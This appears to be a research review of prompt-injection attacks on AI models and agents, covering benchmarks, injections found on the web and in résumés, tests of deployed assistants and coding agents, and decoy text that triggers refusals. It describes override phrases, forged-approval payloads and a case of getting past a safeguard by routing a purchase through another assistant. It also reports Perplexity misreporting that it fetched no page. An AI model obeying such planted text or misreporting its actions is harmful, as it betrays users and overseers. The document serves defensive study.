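xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) still uses AgentDojo and reports an attack success rate of 0.33. That rate is high for attacks that anyone can download, so AgentDojo still reveals a serious weakness in this model.

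### Problems that a reader can't check

A developer chooses which tests to publish and which safeguards to leave on, and few outsiders can repeat the work, so mistakes can last for a while. Gray Swan found that runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier Anthropic cards had used extended reasoning because a default setting had changed. Anthropic disclosed the error and corrected the figures, but readers of the earlier cards could not have noticed it.

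The models may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic admits this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Suspicion could make a model more or less likely to obey injections. Fisher's Qwen model obeyed them because it thought a grader wanted it to, while another model might become more careful.

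Anthropic and OpenAI also report their injection results without matching utility figures. OpenAI says that its training preserves the ability to do legitimate work. This may well be true, but small models in the training experiments sometimes became more secure by abandoning their tasks.

### A security vendor's benchmark

PromptArmor claims that *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark from November 2026, achieves the highest attack success rates of any benchmark on frontier models from every provider. The company sells AI security, so it has more reason to publish high success rates than low ones. This makes the benchmark a useful but not neutral counterweight to the developers' own reports.

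PromptArmor starts with long professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. An automated pipeline adds payloads based on attacks that the company's researchers have found in the real world. The attacker may want to steal data, install ransomware or change a system without permission. The payloads are fitted to the kind of task, but PromptArmor describes no step that rewrites them for each model.

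The company ran all models at medium reasoning effort and reports rates at "k=5", which in Gray Swan's results would mean at least one success in five attempts. The average across the original 21 models was 34.9%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate at 2.4%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 4.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 7.6%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5, both at 10.0%. Meta's Muse Wonder was at 15.2%. The margins of error for these models are about 2 to 5 percentage points, so the order of models with similar rates means little.

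FrontierBreach supports OpenAI's claim of progress. Its rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 33.3%, more than four times the rate for Astra, and Gray Swan's benchmark shows a similar ratio. Both sets of attacks came from outside OpenAI, and both show that Astra is much more secure than Sol, though by a smaller margin than OpenAI's own test does.

FrontierBreach gives less support to Anthropic's lead than Gray Swan's newer set does. On Gray Swan's set, Opus 5 had a lower attack success rate than Astra, and Fable 5.1 had about a fifth of Opus 5's rate. On FrontierBreach, Opus 5 did no better than Astra, and Fable 5.2 did no better than Opus 5. The difference may partly reflect the change from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 and the wide margins of error. But Gray Swan also gives developers attacks from its competitions to train on, so a model could do better on Gray Swan's benchmark than on another company's attacks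 written in a different style.

The largest change on FrontierBreach is between two xAI models. Attacks succeeded in 91.4% of cases against Grok 4.5 and 33.3% against Grok 4.7. PromptArmor's figures can't show whether the drop came from injection training, a filter or some other change to the model.

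## Injections on the live web and in deployed products

Most injections researchers have found on the public web are crude. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages each, for planted text addressed to AI systems. Many of the injections were pranks, such as hidden requests to reply in a silly tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries of their pages to include extra context or to promote their business over others. Others wanted to keep agents away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading.

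A few payloads were designed to steal data, and several sites carried instructions for agents to delete the user's files. Google thinks most of these came from individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. It saw little use of the better standard attacks, the data-theft payloads that security researchers had published in 2025.

Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't publish the number of malicious injections, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

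The number of pages containing injections can also greatly exceed the number of people planting them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found 851 injections in page elements too small for a visitor to see, on 788 pages belonging to only 27 hosts. If Google counted pages, a few owners who added a hidden line to every page of their sites could account for much of the increase.

### What a search for known phrases finds

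The security company Forcepoint published its findings in the same week as Google. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes a search for two versions of "ignore previous instructions" and two of "if you are an LLM". One of the ten payloads was meant to make an agent send $5,000 through PayPal. Others were meant to delete files, steal a secret key, send visitors to a particular site or stop an AI from answering questions about the page.

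Sewani concludes that attackers are using injection as a weapon, and that templates shared between sites suggest organised tooling. The ten examples are weak evidence for this. One is a request for a poem about corn, and another is an instruction to repeat the word "cows" in the summary. The payload requesting a secret key also mentions a "flag", the hacking-contest term for the secret players have to find, so it may belong to a puzzle. Unconnected people copying the same public text would also produce shared templates. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani gives no example of an agent that obeyed an injection.

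Google also started by searching for popular phrases. Gemini then judged whether each suspicious passage was out of place on its page, and people checked the results. The later steps remove false alarms but can't recover a payload the first step missed.

Both searches therefore mainly find standard attacks, which is partly why the attacks they found look crude. The pineapple request, worded as one more step in arranging a visit to the dentist, contains none of the phrases they look for, and Google acknowledges that its method may miss uncommon wording. An attacker targeting one particular user would probably send the injection by email, which no web crawl covers. Common Crawl also excludes most social media.

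Phrase searches also find many pages that only discuss injection. Most of Google's early hits were educational material. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), a web report by the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, begins with a protective instruction to AI agents not to follow the examples in it.

In December 2025, Unit 42 found a more carefully made attack, tailored to AI systems that check advertisements. On a page advertising "military glasses" at a fake discount, the attacker hid text meant to get the page approved, partly by falsely claiming that a compliance team had already approved it. False claims of prior approval had worked in several scenarios of the AgentBeats contest, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which an attack like this one got past a working ad checker.

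### Text copied into résumés

Job seekers are among the few groups known to use standard attacks for their own benefit. Akdemir and Levy, who both work at the job site Indeed, published examples from real résumés on the site in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (2025). Nearly all the examples combine an order to ignore earlier instructions with praise for the candidate, much of it in phrases that circulate online. In every case they identified, the job seeker hid the text from recruiters by making it tiny and white.

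Akdemir and Levy then wrote ten similar strings with help from Gemini and tested them on five OpenAI models from 2025. Each model rated how well a résumé met an employer's criteria. Each experiment put the same string into the résumés of 50 job applications, and the attack counted as a success if the model became significantly less likely to report no evidence that a candidate met a criterion. The success rate is therefore a share of experiments and doesn't measure the chance that one job seeker would benefit.

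Attacks succeeded in 52% of experiments on GPT-4.1 mini, 10% on the larger GPT-4.1 and under 1% on o4-mini, a model that reasons before answering. Success also varied with the wording: across all five models, a plain order to ignore instructions, followed by praise, worked in 17% of experiments. Adding a story that the chief executive had already chosen the candidate worked in 47%, and a plea that a charity would have to close if the candidate didn't get the job worked in 8%.

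Of the ten strings, the plain order is the closest to what people had put in their résumés, so most of them were probably using one of the weaker attacks. The 17% is an average over twelve versions of the prompt, though, eight of which warned about injection. With the best warnings, none of the ten strings worked on GPT-4.1 mini.

The models weren't agents and only returned ratings, so the rates don't predict whether a hidden line would make a recruiter's agent take an action such as sending an interview invitation. Akdemir and Levy also didn't check how the warnings affected the overall quality of the ratings.

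### How deployed systems responded

In June 2026, Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* tested consumer products with a made-up brand of earbuds. The testers built a fake review page for each assistant, pasted the page's address into the chat and asked whether there was anything to know before buying. Each page had hidden instructions for any AI to call the earbuds the best available and to add a code unique to that page. The server log recorded which assistants had actually fetched their page.

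Nine assistants retrieved the page. Mistral's followed the hidden request, adding the praise and the code it asked for to an otherwise sensible summary. Claude, Grok and Kimi refused and warned the user about the page. Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and ERNIE answered the question without following or mentioning the hidden request. Perplexity told the user it couldn't retrieve the page, but the log showed that it had, and its suggested follow-up questions repeated details from the page.

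ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI never fetched the page, so their runs don't show whether they would resist the injection. Excluding them makes "one in nine" a fairer summary than "one in twelve", but both figures are counts of products, not attack success rates. Every assistant except Perplexity was run only once, and an assistant that obeyed such text 30% of the time would still pass a single run 70% of the time.

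The request was also nearly harmless and as obvious as the testers could make it, so Mistral's failure is more informative than the other eight results.

The page also contained a visible lie, an anonymous claim that the battery failed after about three months. All eight assistants that answered from the page repeated it, four as fact and four with a note that it was unverified. Someone could damage a product more with a false review than with a hidden instruction, and training a model to ignore instructions in web pages wouldn't prevent this.

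In *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026), Martin Monperrus tested whether agents would obey hidden instructions on his website over eleven days in April 2026. His pages contained one of three hidden payloads, chosen at random. One imitated the formats that several AI products use for tool calls, another was an ordinary sentence, and the third imitated a system reminder. Each asked the agent to visit an address on the site and include the payload's number and the agent's name.

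The log recorded 48 requests from outside. Eleven included a payload's number, but none of those also gave a real name. Another table in the results lists ten requests with a payload number, out of 47. Of the eleven, three had the first payload's number, two the second's and six the third's, which is too few to compare the styles.

Monperrus counts the requests from GPTBot and Baiduspider, the crawlers of OpenAI and Baidu, as cases of carrying out the injection. A simpler explanation is that the crawlers collected the address from the page and visited it, which doesn't require a language model. GPTBot left the name blank or sent the payload's placeholder unchanged, as a program would if it had just copied the address. Monperrus himself interprets similar requests from ByteDance's crawler this way. One request from Baidu's crawler did give the name "claude", which is harder to explain, but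 it had no payload number.

The experiment therefore produced no clear case of an agent obeying the hidden text. It also can't show that agents resist, because there is no evidence that many visited the site. It ended early when someone reported the text to the site's host.

### Real attacks on coding agents

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected text hidden on the code-sharing site GitHub and addressed to AI systems. It replayed 43 real attacks on five current models, so it did not have to wait for agents to encounter them. Each model played the agent that the attacker had targeted, with simulated tools, and responded once to each attack.

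Four of the five models never carried out an injected instruction. The fifth did so in several cases. In one, it contacted the attacker's server and printed the computer's environment variables, which often contain passwords. In four others, where its job was to sort incoming reports, it applied the labels the attacker wanted. One of those four attacks used a forged note from a project's maintainer, and another used forged operating instructions. Attackers on GitHub evidently sometimes tailor a payload to the agent's job, and the phrase searches of the wider web would probably miss such payloads.

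The good results need qualification. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16, which would leave the maintainers' work undone. In 24 other runs, Sonnet named the injection and still completed the legitimate task. The test also scored multi-step attacks on the first step alone, so a model that would have obeyed later could look safe.

Many of the payloads were in HTML comments, which browsers don't display. Removing the comments before the agent reads a page would stop these attacks however they were worded, but it would also remove hidden instructions that maintainers wrote for legitimate reasons.

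### Bespoke attacks on commercial agents

Researchers who design an attack for a particular product have done much better than people who plant injections on websites. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (July 2026) demonstrated three attacks on Anthropic's products. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) reports that versions of them also worked on agents from Google and OpenAI.

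In one case, a user asked a browser agent about a product's reviews, and a planted review made the agent click "Buy Now" when it was trying to open the rest of a review. In another, a GitHub comment made a coding agent run a stranger's command as though a trusted maintainer had recommended it. In a third, a coding agent judged malicious code safe and moved to merge it into a project.

These payloads supply false facts rather than instructions, such as who wrote a comment, and the agent then does what its user asked on the basis of those facts. By a strict definition this isn't prompt injection, since the agent never follows an attacker's instruction. For the same reason, training a model to ignore instructions in outside text doesn't address the attack. Ordinary software might do better against these payloads than against injections, because a browser can identify each button and GitHub records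 who wrote each comment.

The Claude products asked the user for permission before the harmful step in all three demonstrations, so each attack also needed the user's approval. That approval may not be hard to get. The Hacker News points out that the browser agent didn't say which element it was about to click or why. The coding agents did explain themselves, but their explanations relied on the same false information.

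Adversa AI, a security company, reports a second case from July, in which researchers at Intezer used hidden text on a web page to make Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, change its own settings. Kiro then started a program under the attacker's control, with all of the developer's access. The flaw got a severity score of up to 8.8 out of 10, and version 0.11.130 of Kiro fixed it. Because the fix was a product update, it presumably limits what the agent can do to its settings and doesn't rely on the model recognising later injections.

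OpenAI's response to a similar demonstration was less specific. The security company Zenity showed in August that a web page could make the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser message all of a user's WhatsApp contacts, when the user had only asked it to sign up for a newsletter. According to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon, but Atlas then asked Amazon's shopping assistant to complete it, and the assistant did. Zenity had reported its findings in January, and OpenAI said that it had strengthened Atlas's protections since then. OpenAI's statement doesn't make clear whether the WhatsApp attack still works. Zenity nevertheless considered Atlas the best protected of the browser agents it tested.

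A demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but gives little idea of how often it would work or how many attempts the researchers needed. Researchers also rarely publicise the products they failed to break, so comparing these cases with the four models that resisted all 43 attacks from GitHub does not show that bespoke attacks always succeed.

News reports also tend to group different kinds of attack together. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) includes another July attack on Claude's browser extension, in which a second extension forges the user's click. That attack needs no planted text, so a model's resistance to injection does not protect against it.

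### Planted text as a defence

Planted text can also stop an agent that an attacker is using. Tracebit sells decoys, such as fake passwords, that alert a company when an intruder touches them. For *Context Bombs* (2026), Tracebit put a short text inside one decoy and let AI agents attack a simulated corporate account on Amazon's cloud. The account had about 300 resources and ten deliberate weaknesses. Tracebit scored 152 runs with five models, some with the planted text and some without any decoy.

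Claude Opus 4.8 gained full administrator access in 93% of runs without it and in none with it. Across all five models, the rate of full administrator access fell from 57% to 5%, and the share of runs in which the agent completed at least one of the ten attacks fell from 91% to 15%.

The text mentions a subject that the model's safety measures treat as dangerous, so the agent refuses to go on or the provider's filter cuts it off. Sensitive biological topics stopped Opus and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while topics that are politically sensitive in China worked best on Chinese models running on Chinese providers' servers. An ordinary injection exploits the model's readiness to follow instructions to make it carry out the attacker's task, whereas this method halts the agent by exploiting caution that developers built in deliberately.

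Injected text could stop an agent that was already breaking into a computer system by triggering a refusal on another subject. Tracebit had an exemption from Anthropic that let Opus carry out cyberattacks for research, but a text about biology could still make it refuse. Tracebit mostly avoided hacking as a subject, since an agent that had reached the decoy was plainly willing to hack.

These texts are bespoke in that Tracebit chose the subject for the model. It also tried many candidates on agents in a smaller simulation and discarded most of them. Texts that caused a refusal in an otherwise empty conversation usually failed on an agent that had already read tens of thousands of tokens. Adding standard injection techniques, such as a show of urgency, often helped, so the distinction between triggering caution and commanding attention isn't entirely clear.

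The experiment was small for the number of conditions. If Tracebit divided the 152 runs evenly, each model had about 15 with the text and 15 without. Zero successes in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%, so the result doesn't show that Opus could never get past such a decoy, though the fall from 93% is far too large to be chance. Tracebit also sells the product, and it didn't test OpenAI's models or models with their safety training removed. An attacker who knew about the method could switch to one of those or filter the text out before the agent read it.

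The same method could be used against legitimate agents. An email containing this kind of text might stop the agent that was looking for the dentist's message. Training the model to ignore instructions in emails might not help, because the text can work just by mentioning a subject, without giving any instructions. According to Tracebit, malware authors have already added such text to malicious software so that AI tools would refuse to analyse it.
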